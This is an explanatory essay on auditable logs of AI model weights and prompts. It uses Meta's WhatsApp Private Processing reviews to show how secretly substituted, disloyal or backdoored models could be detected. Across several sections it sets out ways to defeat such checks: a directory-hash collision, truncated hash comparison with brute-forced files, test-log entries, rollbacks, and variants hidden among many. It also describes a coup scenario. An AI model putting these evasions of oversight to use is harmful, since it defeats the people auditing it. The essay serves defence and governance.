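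A large public buyer could start sooner than either of these, because it only has to put a condition in its contracts. According to Altiorem's summary, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends adding audit requirements to public procurement, particularly in health and defence. Banerjee and Aarne report that the potential value of the American defence department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023, when the department accounted for 95% of federal spending on AI. A contract could require the supplier to log every system it serves to the department, let an auditor confirm that those systems match the log, and forgo payment for any period in which it served anything else. This would protect the department well, but other customers would benefit only if the supplier used the same log entries for them.

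### What the law asks for

The European Union already has a form with a space for a model's hash. It is in the transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The form's "Model authenticity" field is for evidence of where the model came from and that it is genuine. The form suggests a secure hash if the developer distributes the model's files, or a web address if it offers the model as a service.

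For a closed model, a web address is enough, though it shows only where to send queries and does not identify the model's weights. The developer does not have to publish the field. It goes to the EU's AI Office or national authorities only when the AI Office requests it, and they must keep it confidential. Companies that build products on the model do not receive it. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing some of their documentation. It also requires them to keep old versions for ten years, which could help an investigator later.

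This chapter therefore requires neither a public hash nor an independent check that the served model matches the reviewed one. The Code has a separate safety chapter for the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the four legal duties behind it: evaluating models, reducing serious risks, reporting incidents and keeping models secure. None refers to a hash, though the duty to keep models secure could support a requirement to check for swapped weights. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their own requirements for leading developers, so the European form does not determine what the law requires elsewhere.

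Regulators may be able to demand more information than the form requires. The Commission's powers to request information, gain access to models and recall them were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It could then presumably demand the hash of a closed model and send someone to check it against the model on the servers. The power to recall a model is also close to a browser's power to refuse a connection. But a regulator that acts after months of correspondence deters much less than software that refuses a connection within seconds.

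### Models used only inside the company

All of these clients deal with models that the company offers to others. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that a developer usually has many more, including internal research models, preview versions for partners, versions trained for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. Some customers receive special weights for their own data centres. An audit of the public chatbot may therefore be correct and still miss the riskiest system the company runs.

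In Forethought's coup scenario, the secret loyalties begin in such systems, so most of the work toward the coup is done before a ministry's software could refuse an unlogged model.

The program that assigns jobs to the company's GPUs could act as the client and refuse to load any checkpoint without a log entry. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that such records include who approved a deployment, what testing it had and how the model should behave. This check would make it much harder for an engineer to run a private copy unnoticed, but the company's leaders could order an exception.

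*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, goes further. It lists rules that the United States, China and other governments might agree on even without trusting each other. One would require developers to give an independent body a cryptographic commitment, such as a hash, for every checkpoint during and after training, and for the software around each model. The body would not see the weights, but a developer could not later deny having had a checkpoint or swap it for a less problematic one.

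A developer could still leave a checkpoint out of the log. Finding the omission requires accounting for how the developer uses its computers. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors look at how much computing hardware a company has and what it uses each part for, because a gap could be a sign that the company is hiding something. If Example AI has 100,000 GPUs and its records cover the use of only 90,000, the auditor should ask about the other 10,000. Researchers at the AViD workshop discussed sensors that measure a data centre's power use, which would give a rough check on those records without revealing the company's secrets. A small hidden model would probably go unnoticed, since it could run on a few machines that also do legitimate work.

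### When a mismatch is found

Not every mismatch justifies switching off a service. The right response depends on how strong the evidence is:

| Evidence | What it shows | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Two signed entries for one version | The developer broke its promise of one system per version | Publish both and ask for an explanation |
| A valid attestation for an unlogged system | The machine loaded something that is not in the log | Clients refuse it immediately |
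| A replay that gives a different answer | A different model, different settings or numerical noise | Repeat the test on more answers |
| A suspicious statistical test | Something about the service may have changed | Ask the developer, then test again |

*CertClaim* (2026), a proposal for checking which model is behind a coding assistant, argues that existing statistical tests wrongly assume that a service never changes, so they flag honest providers that have made permitted changes or miss models derived from the claimed one. Making the test more tolerant does not solve both problems. A detailed log would help by giving the auditor a list of permitted configurations. She could calibrate her test on those and would have a much better reason to be suspicious of anything else.

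The next task is to establish who is to blame. Certificate Transparency logs helped people do this when they traced a set of unauthorised certificates to Symantec. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) uses automated proofs to examine whether the system's evidence identifies every party whose misconduct caused a problem, and no innocent ones. Treitz finds that the basic system meets this standard only if the log operator is honest. The operator no longer has to be honest if Chrome's checks on whether certificates are in the logs as promised are added, but gossip between browsers doesn't have this effect.

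Suppose a server attests to a hash that is missing from the model log. The developer may never have submitted it, the log operator may have accepted the entry and then left it out, or a cloud company may have loaded the wrong file. The operator is at fault if the developer has a signed receipt from the log, and the developer is at fault if the cloud company has a signed order to load that file. Each of them should therefore keep such records long enough for problems to come to light. In the auditing scheme by Guo and colleagues, the server can delete its data about an answer after a set time if nobody has asked for an audit, so a ministry that notices a problem months later may find the evidence gone.

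Treitz's analysis doesn't cover punishment, and a model log would need rules for it before the first incident. Sensible rules would require the developer to name a contact who must answer within a day, so that reports don't get lost as they did at Cloudflare. The developer would also have to preserve the unlogged checkpoint for an auditor, tell the customers who received it, and return to the last reviewed version if that version is still safe to use. For an honest mistake, nothing further might be required. After a deliberate substitution, buyers could end their contracts and software makers could stop accepting the developer's release key.

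Refusal is also harder for the customer than on the web. A website can replace a rejected certificate within minutes, but a ministry that rejects its only AI model may have to stop work. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy from several developers so they can use one company's models to check another's. The same arrangement would let the ministry turn off Example Chat and switch to another model on the day it found the mismatch.

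## Logging a model whose weights are secret

In the sample log entry for Example Chat, the hash of the weights begins with 3fa9. Example AI keeps the weights secret, so most readers of the log have only the hash.

People who cannot see the weights can still compare a logged hash with other hashes. If the entries for versions 4.1.3 and 4.1.4 have the same weight hash, the company has stated that it did not change the weights. If a court demands the weights in 2031, it can hash the file it receives and check whether the company logged that hash in 2027. The company cannot give the court a model altered to hide something and still match the old hash.

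The hash doesn't reveal the model's contents, though. Changing one weight and training a new model from scratch both produce an unrelated hash, so readers can't tell a trivial update from a complete replacement. They also can't tell what data the model learned from or whether it has a hidden loyalty.

A hash used in this way is a simple commitment, which should bind the company to one file and hide its contents. SHA-256 does the first for any file, but it hides the contents only if outsiders cannot guess them.

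### Why prompts need a salt

Suppose Example AI keeps its system prompt secret and publishes an ordinary SHA-256 hash of it. A rival has an old copy of the prompt and suspects that the company has since added a sentence telling the model not to criticise a certain government. The rival writes 1,000 versions of the sentence, puts each of 195 country names into every version, and tries 20 positions in the prompt:

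```
1,000 × 195 × 20 = 3.9 million guesses
```

A laptop can hash that many prompts in a few minutes. If one of the hashes matches, the rival has the whole current prompt. The hash would also let users confirm a leak. Users sometimes persuade a chatbot to repeat its instructions, and without a hash they can't be sure it repeated them correctly.

A salt prevents both. It is a random value, for example 32 bytes long, that the company puts in front of the prompt before hashing:

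```
commitment = SHA-256(salt || prompt)
```

There are 2²⁵⁶ possible salts, so even someone who has the exact prompt cannot check it against the commitment without the salt. An auditor therefore needs both the prompt and the salt. To reveal the prompt, the company publishes both, and anyone can recompute the commitment.

The company should choose a new salt whenever the prompt changes, because revealing an old prompt would otherwise also reveal the salt that protects the current one. If the prompt hasn't changed, the company should keep the old commitment so that readers can see this. The company must also keep the salt, because without it nobody can check the prompt against the log. Somebody else should have a copy too, since a company with something to hide might benefit from losing the salt.

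Weights don't need a salt because nobody could guess them all. Even a fairly small model, with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, contains 128 billion bits. People can only use the hash to check a file they already have. For instance, if Example Chat were secretly a renamed open model, people could hash the open model's files in the same format and find the match, which customers would probably want to know about.

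### WhatsApp's private models and prompts

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, cannot read them. This makes it hard to offer AI features such as summaries of unread messages, because a large model has to run on a server. Meta built Private Processing to run the models in trusted execution environments. Its main purpose is privacy, but it also puts hashes of secret weights and prompts in a log run by Cloudflare, so it is a good test of what such a log can do.

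Meta hired two security firms to review the system in early 2025. For Trail of Bits, Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, explain that researchers can inspect the software, while Meta shows the weights and prompts only to outside contractors under confidentiality agreements. The check that connects the log to a running model works roughly as follows, according to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), which Meta last updated on 20 October 2026:

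1. Meta archives the model and sends its hash to Cloudflare.
2. Cloudflare adds the hash to a list for that kind of file. It returns a signed, dated statement, which Meta calls a transparency proof.
3. A server starts a protected virtual machine and gives it the model and the proof. Software inside the virtual machine hashes the model and compares the result with the proof.
4. The virtual machine includes the proof in its attestation.
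5. Another protected program, the Orchestrator, checks this attestation before it passes on any messages.
6. The user's phone checks the Orchestrator's own attestation and proofs before it sends the messages.

The phone therefore relies on the Orchestrator to check the model. When Hess and colleagues did their review, Meta was considering forwarding the evidence about the models to the phone as well.

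Meta accepts a file as valid if it is on a trusted list, has not expired, has a proof with a valid signature, and does not appear on the checker's list of revoked files, which must be current. Meta does not require a reviewer's approval, so phones will accept new weights that Meta logs even if no one outside the company has examined them.

The contractors' work also goes out of date with each new model. Meta's current paper describes the private files as "maintained internally". Outside reviews may still be taking place, but the phone's check doesn't show users when the last one happened.

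The other firm, NCC Group, did examine the prompts and models. In *Security and Privacy Assessment*, Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) judged that the three prompts suited their tasks and that both models appeared "fit for purpose". One model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, has public weights, so only the other, which checked whether the summaries met Meta's standards, tested the review of secret weights. Fitness for a task is also a modest standard. Lamerton and Roger's audits mostly missed a narrow loyalty even though they were looking for such loyalties.

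### The Trail of Bits review

Six Trail of Bits consultants examined the system from 3 to 28 February 2025 and published their final report in August. They made 28 findings, of which they rated 8 high, 4 medium, 4 low and 12 informational. Meta had resolved 16 of them by then, including six of the high ones, and partly resolved another four. Six findings bear directly on whether the log can expose a substituted model:

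| Finding | Problem | Severity | Status in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | Outsiders could not rebuild the software images | High | Partly resolved |
| 19 | Hashes of private files ignored the file names | Low | Unresolved |
| 20 | Phones accepted entries from test logs | High | Resolved |
| 21 | Old proofs stayed valid | Informational | Resolved |
| 23 | A failed check did not stop the service | Low | Resolved |
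| 27 | Nothing linked the log's epochs to each other | Informational | Unresolved |

Finding 23 was probably the most serious of the six for model substitution, despite its low rating. The consultants altered a private file so that it no longer matched its logged hash. The check failed with an error, but the main service started anyway, because the server was set to run the check first but not to require that it succeed. Someone could therefore have swapped the weights without the user being able to notice. Meta added that requirement, and a new test confirmed that the service no longer starts if the check fails.

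Finding 20 was that phones didn't check which log a proof came from. Cloudflare kept several logs for Meta, including some for testing. An engineer could have entered a malicious image in a test log that nobody monitored, then used that image to answer real users. The same flaw affected proofs for weights and prompts. Phones now accept proofs only from certain logs, and Meta's current paper describes a separate log for each kind of file, including one for language models and one for prompts.

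The old proofs in finding 21 let an engineer roll back to a flawed version, because its original proof was still valid. Meta responded by giving proofs an expiry date. Proofs for virtual machine images now expire after some weeks, while those for models, which Meta updates irregularly, last for months. To block a file sooner, Meta can add it to a list of revoked files, which it publishes every three hours and which is valid for 24 hours. The phone also sends its clock time, and the server uses the later of that time and its own, so a dishonest host can't get an expired proof accepted by setting the server's clock back.

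Revocation would work well against a rogue engineer, but much less well if Meta's leaders wanted to keep an old model in service, because they could leave it off the list of revoked models.

### Two directories with one hash

Finding 19 is easiest to follow with the example that Hess and colleagues give. Meta stored each private item as a directory of files. To compute its hash, the software hashed the contents of every file, put the results in the alphabetical order of the file names, and hashed them together. The names determined the order but did not go into the hash. These two directories therefore have the same one:

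```
Directory 1
  summarize_long_conversations.json     LONG PROMPT
  summarize_short_conversations.json    SHORT PROMPT

Directory 2
  ignored.json                          LONG PROMPT
  summarize_long_conversations.json     SHORT PROMPT

Hash of either directory:
  SHA-256( SHA-256(LONG PROMPT) || SHA-256(SHORT PROMPT) )
```

With the second directory, the service would use the short prompt for long conversations. That would do little harm, but the same trick could work with checkpoints. Suppose A is the reviewed checkpoint and B a disloyal one:

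```
Shown to the reviewer:   backup.bin = B     model.bin  = A
Loaded by the server:    model.bin  = B     unused.bin = A
```

In both cases the software hashes B first and A second, so the hash is the same. The reviewer has received both files and computed the right hash, but she tested A, and the server runs B. A careful reviewer would ask why the directory contains a second set of weights, though a less careful one might accept the explanation that it is a backup.

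The remedy is to include the file names in the hash. Hess and colleagues recommend packing the directory into one archive file that preserves its structure, then hashing that file. They also suggest adding a label for the file's purpose, which the server would check before using the file.

The review's opening summary lists this problem as resolved, but the finding itself and appendix F, which gives a more detailed account of Meta's fixes, both list it as unresolved. Meta replied that private files cannot run unmeasured code on the server, and that its code reviews and access controls make the attack harder while it considers longer-term changes. This deals with the attack Hess and colleagues described, in which a malicious checkpoint runs code when the server loads it. But a model can be disloyal just by producing different text, without running any new code.

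Meta's current paper describes a loader that checks the name, version and hash of each package. Checking a package's name does not check the names of the files inside it, so these checks would not fix the flaw unless Meta also changed how it computes the hash.

The formula has no salt either. If Meta hashes its prompts exactly as the example shows, anyone who obtains a prompt can use the public hash to confirm that it is genuine.

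### Images that outsiders could not rebuild

All of these checks depend on the software that performs them. According to Finding 18, Meta's builds, like Apple's, were not reproducible, so outsiders could not confirm which source code produced the server's image. Meta's own controls also had a gap, because an engineer manually compiled the program that starts the virtual machine and the server fetched it from internal storage.

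Hess and colleagues describe how one engineer could exploit this. He changes the start-up program so that it compares only the first 4 bytes of a hash instead of all 32. The program still works normally, so tests don't reveal the change. He then makes many versions of a malicious file until one has a hash with the right first 4 bytes. This takes about 2³², or 4.3 billion, attempts, which is practical, whereas matching all 32 bytes is not. The image is in the public log the whole time. The consultants thought that probably nobody, even within Meta, would ever discover such a change.

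Meta replied that it had introduced automatic builds that record where each program came from, and that it was working towards images that outsiders could reproduce. It had also moved the summarising model to vLLM, an open-source program. The consultants accepted this as a partial fix. The changes make a lone engineer's attack much harder, but outsiders still can't verify the image from the source code alone, so they have to trust Meta's build system.

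### Epochs without links

Cloudflare divides its log into epochs, which are numbered and dated editions. It signs each one, but at the time of the review an epoch contained nothing that linked it to the previous one. Cloudflare could therefore have shown two researchers different hashes for epoch 40, one in March and the other in June, both with valid signatures. To rule this out across 1,000 epochs, the researchers would have had to compare their hashes for all 1,000.

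Hess and colleagues suggest including the previous epoch's hash in each new one. If T is the new material and D is the resulting hash, then:

```
D41 = SHA-256(D40 || T41)
D42 = SHA-256(D41 || T42)
```

Two people who have the same D42 must have the same history, so one comparison is enough. The longer-term recommendation is a Merkle tree, which would also give short proofs.

They rated the finding as informational because collusion between Meta and Cloudflare was outside the scope of their review. Meta replied that an attack needed two separate companies, and that future versions would replace this trust with cryptographic checks. More than a year later, a footnote in Meta's paper still describes the log as a "simple log" and not a Merkle tree. Meta could link epochs without a tree, so the footnote doesn't show that the problem remains. But witnesses like those described earlier need a consistency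 proof, which a Merkle tree provides efficiently.

Trusting Cloudflare is reasonable if the threat is one engineer at Meta, but much less so if the threat is Meta's leaders. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that Cloudflare's contract is with Meta, not WhatsApp's users, so users ultimately rely on Cloudflare's incentive to protect its reputation.

### How NCC Group's review differed

NCC Group spent 115 person-days on its review, considerably more than Trail of Bits, and made 21 findings, none rated above medium. Meta fixed 16 of them, accepted the risk of four and left one open because of planned development.

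The two firms agreed on much of the substance but rated its severity differently. For example, both noticed that old proofs stayed valid, but NCC Group gave this one of its three medium ratings, while Trail of Bits rated it informational. Counting "high" findings is therefore a poor way to compare two reviews or two companies' systems.

The two reviews also differed on whether Meta could swap the weights. Bakos Lang and colleagues at NCC Group, who worked mainly by reading source code, concluded that the transparency proofs would expose the change and that the server would block it at start-up. That may well be true of the repaired system, but Trail of Bits had altered a private file and found that the service still started. A log of AI models needs both code review and tests of the running system, and every new version of the server should have to pass a test in which someone deliberately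 gives it the wrong weights.

Bakos Lang and colleagues at NCC Group wrote that the benefits of logging secret files were harder to argue for, and they asked for a precise procedure that every repeat review would follow. They also objected to Meta's use of the term "inclusion proof" for what was only a signature from Cloudflare.

On each visit, the reviewer could list the hash of every weight file and prompt logged since her last one, obtain each file, recompute its hash and repeat a fixed set of tests. She would then publish the hashes of the files she had reviewed and of any she had requested but not received. The confidentiality agreement should cover the contents of the files, but not their hashes or any refusal by Meta to provide a file.

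### Escrow and later disclosure

Bakos Lang and colleagues also suggested depositing the private files with a third party, an arrangement called escrow. If anyone later raised concerns, an investigator could find out exactly what the protected machines had been running.

The online proposal to put an identity hash in every model's ID includes a more ambitious version of this idea. It has three steps:

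1. Each version in service has a hash in its ID and runs deterministically, so that others can replay its answers.
2. The developer runs the tests for its system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) inside a trusted execution environment, which records the complete transcripts, hashes of the inputs and an attestation.
3. The developer places an identical copy of the system in escrow, with a schedule for disclosure that it fixes in advance.

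The second step is meant to let outsiders check whether a published transcript is complete and came from the released model. A company could still record five complete runs and publish only the one in which the model behaved best. It should therefore log each run before it starts, so that the four missing transcripts would be obvious.

For the third step, the proposal suggests publishing the old model's weights once public models surpass it on every risk that developers track. Publishing them would then add little danger and would let anyone check the hash and the transcripts. Until then, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the model had produced particular answers.

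The company could hand over an encrypted file of random numbers instead of the weights, so a trusted execution environment should hash the weights before it encrypts them. The deposit should also include the prompts, their salts and the inference software, because the weights alone would not reproduce the service. To reduce the risk of theft, the company could divide the decryption key among five holders so that any three can open the file. Two dishonest holders could not leak the model on their own, and the other three could still disclose it.

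Somebody also has to decide when public models have caught up. A developer could always name one more risk on which its old model was still ahead. A better rule would set a deadline and let an independent panel postpone it for stated reasons. Courts and safety institutes could get access much earlier than the public.

Disclosure years later can deter people who expect to be around when it happens. If Example AI's chief executive logs a disloyal model in 2027, he has to consider that researchers with better tools may examine it in 2032, when he still has a reputation and a fortune to lose. The engineers he asks for help and an auditor tempted to do careless work have to consider the same thing.

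Disclosing the weights years later cannot undo the harm. If the model put flaws into the ministry's software in 2027, a foreign service may have used them for five years by the time anyone finds out. Later disclosure also wouldn't deter someone who needs the model to work only once. A leader who used the model to seize power in 2028 would control the courts by 2032, and perhaps the escrow agents too. Researchers might also miss a backdoor if they didn't know the password that activates it.

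Escrow also makes logging a disloyal model riskier than serving it unlogged, so escrow is much more useful when clients refuse unlogged models.

### Unexplained variants

A company could also hide a bad model among many harmless ones. Suppose Example AI logs 60 variants of one model in a year. It says that they are compressed copies for different chips, regional versions and special versions for large customers. All 60 hashes look like random strings. If the auditor has time to test ten, and one variant is disloyal, the chance that she picks it at random is

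```
10 / 60 = about 17%
```

and she might still miss the loyalty when she tests it.

The best remedy is to require every variant's entry to record its origin, giving the hash of the parent model and the program that turned the parent into the variant. For a mechanical change such as rounding, a trusted execution environment can certify this link, as described earlier. If 48 of the 60 variants have such certificates, only 12 are left to test. An auditor with ten tests then has an 83% chance of picking the disloyal one among them, and two more tests would cover all 12.

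A certificate shows where a variant came from but doesn't show that it is safe, so the auditor should still test one copy in each format. Clients should refuse any variant that has neither a certificate nor an audit. Expiry dates like those in WhatsApp's log would also help, because variants the company no longer uses would drop out without anyone having to explain them.

### Auditors who cannot compute the hash

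Developers have good reasons not to give auditors their weights. Hess and colleagues list a contractor leaking the weights as one of the threats to WhatsApp's system. But an auditor without the weights has to get the hash from the company, which could give her the hash of model A while she tests model B, or the reverse.

The clean room described earlier can solve this, but only if it protects the company and the auditor from each other, whereas a trusted execution environment usually protects one user from the owner of the machine. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a report on such "double-blind" evaluations. The two sides agree beforehand on open-source code for the machine to run, so neither can change it later to extract the other's secrets. One of the evaluations, with Singapore's AI Safety Institute, used private prompts designed to draw out content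 that would be harmful in Singapore.

For a model log, the agreed code should also hash the weights, using exactly the method named in the log entry. The company would supply the weights, the system prompt and the salt used in the prompt commitment. The auditor would receive one attested report containing her test results, the weight hash and the prompt commitment. She could then sign the hash and the commitment with her own key and publish them.

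If the company refuses, clients that insist on audited models should treat its model as unaudited. This would give the company a reason to change its mind if it wants to sell to those clients.

### Entries that reveal commercial plans

A log can reveal business secrets even when every file stays hidden. If Example AI always adds an entry three weeks before a launch, its rivals will learn to prepare for a launch whenever a new entry appears. Readers can also guess at parts of a product from the names of the lists alone. WhatsApp's log, for example, includes a list for "trending topics" and another for the thresholds of integrity checks.

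Logging the model a few seconds before launch avoids most of this, but then there is no public evidence that the auditor tested it beforehand. A better method is to commit early and reveal the details later:

1. Every day at noon, the company logs one salted commitment to its private list of models, even if the list has not changed.
2. The auditor logs a salted commitment to the hash she tested, without naming the product.
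3. On launch day, both publish the details and the salts, and the company adds a proof that the model was on its private list on the earlier date.

The daily commitment doesn't reveal when a new model arrives or how many models there are. The auditor's entry could still give rivals a hint, so she should also publish on a fixed schedule.

This method makes a new kind of fraud possible. The company could put both A and B on its private list, reveal A to the public, and give the ministry a private proof that B is on the list. The proof would be valid, and the ministry might mistake it for proof that B was publicly logged. Clients must therefore accept a model only after the company has published its full entry in the log, even if they have proof that the model is on the private list.

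Some details, such as the name of a customer with its own variant of the model, may have to stay confidential after the launch. Meta has a similar problem when suppliers send it security fixes that are not yet public. It logs the hash of the new software immediately but may withhold the software itself, typically for up to 90 days. Hess and colleagues recommend that Meta commit to a maximum delay and, if it cannot publish in time, pay an independent reviewer to examine the changes and report publicly on the result. An AI developer could similarly show the auditor the confidential details immediately and tell the public when it will publish them.
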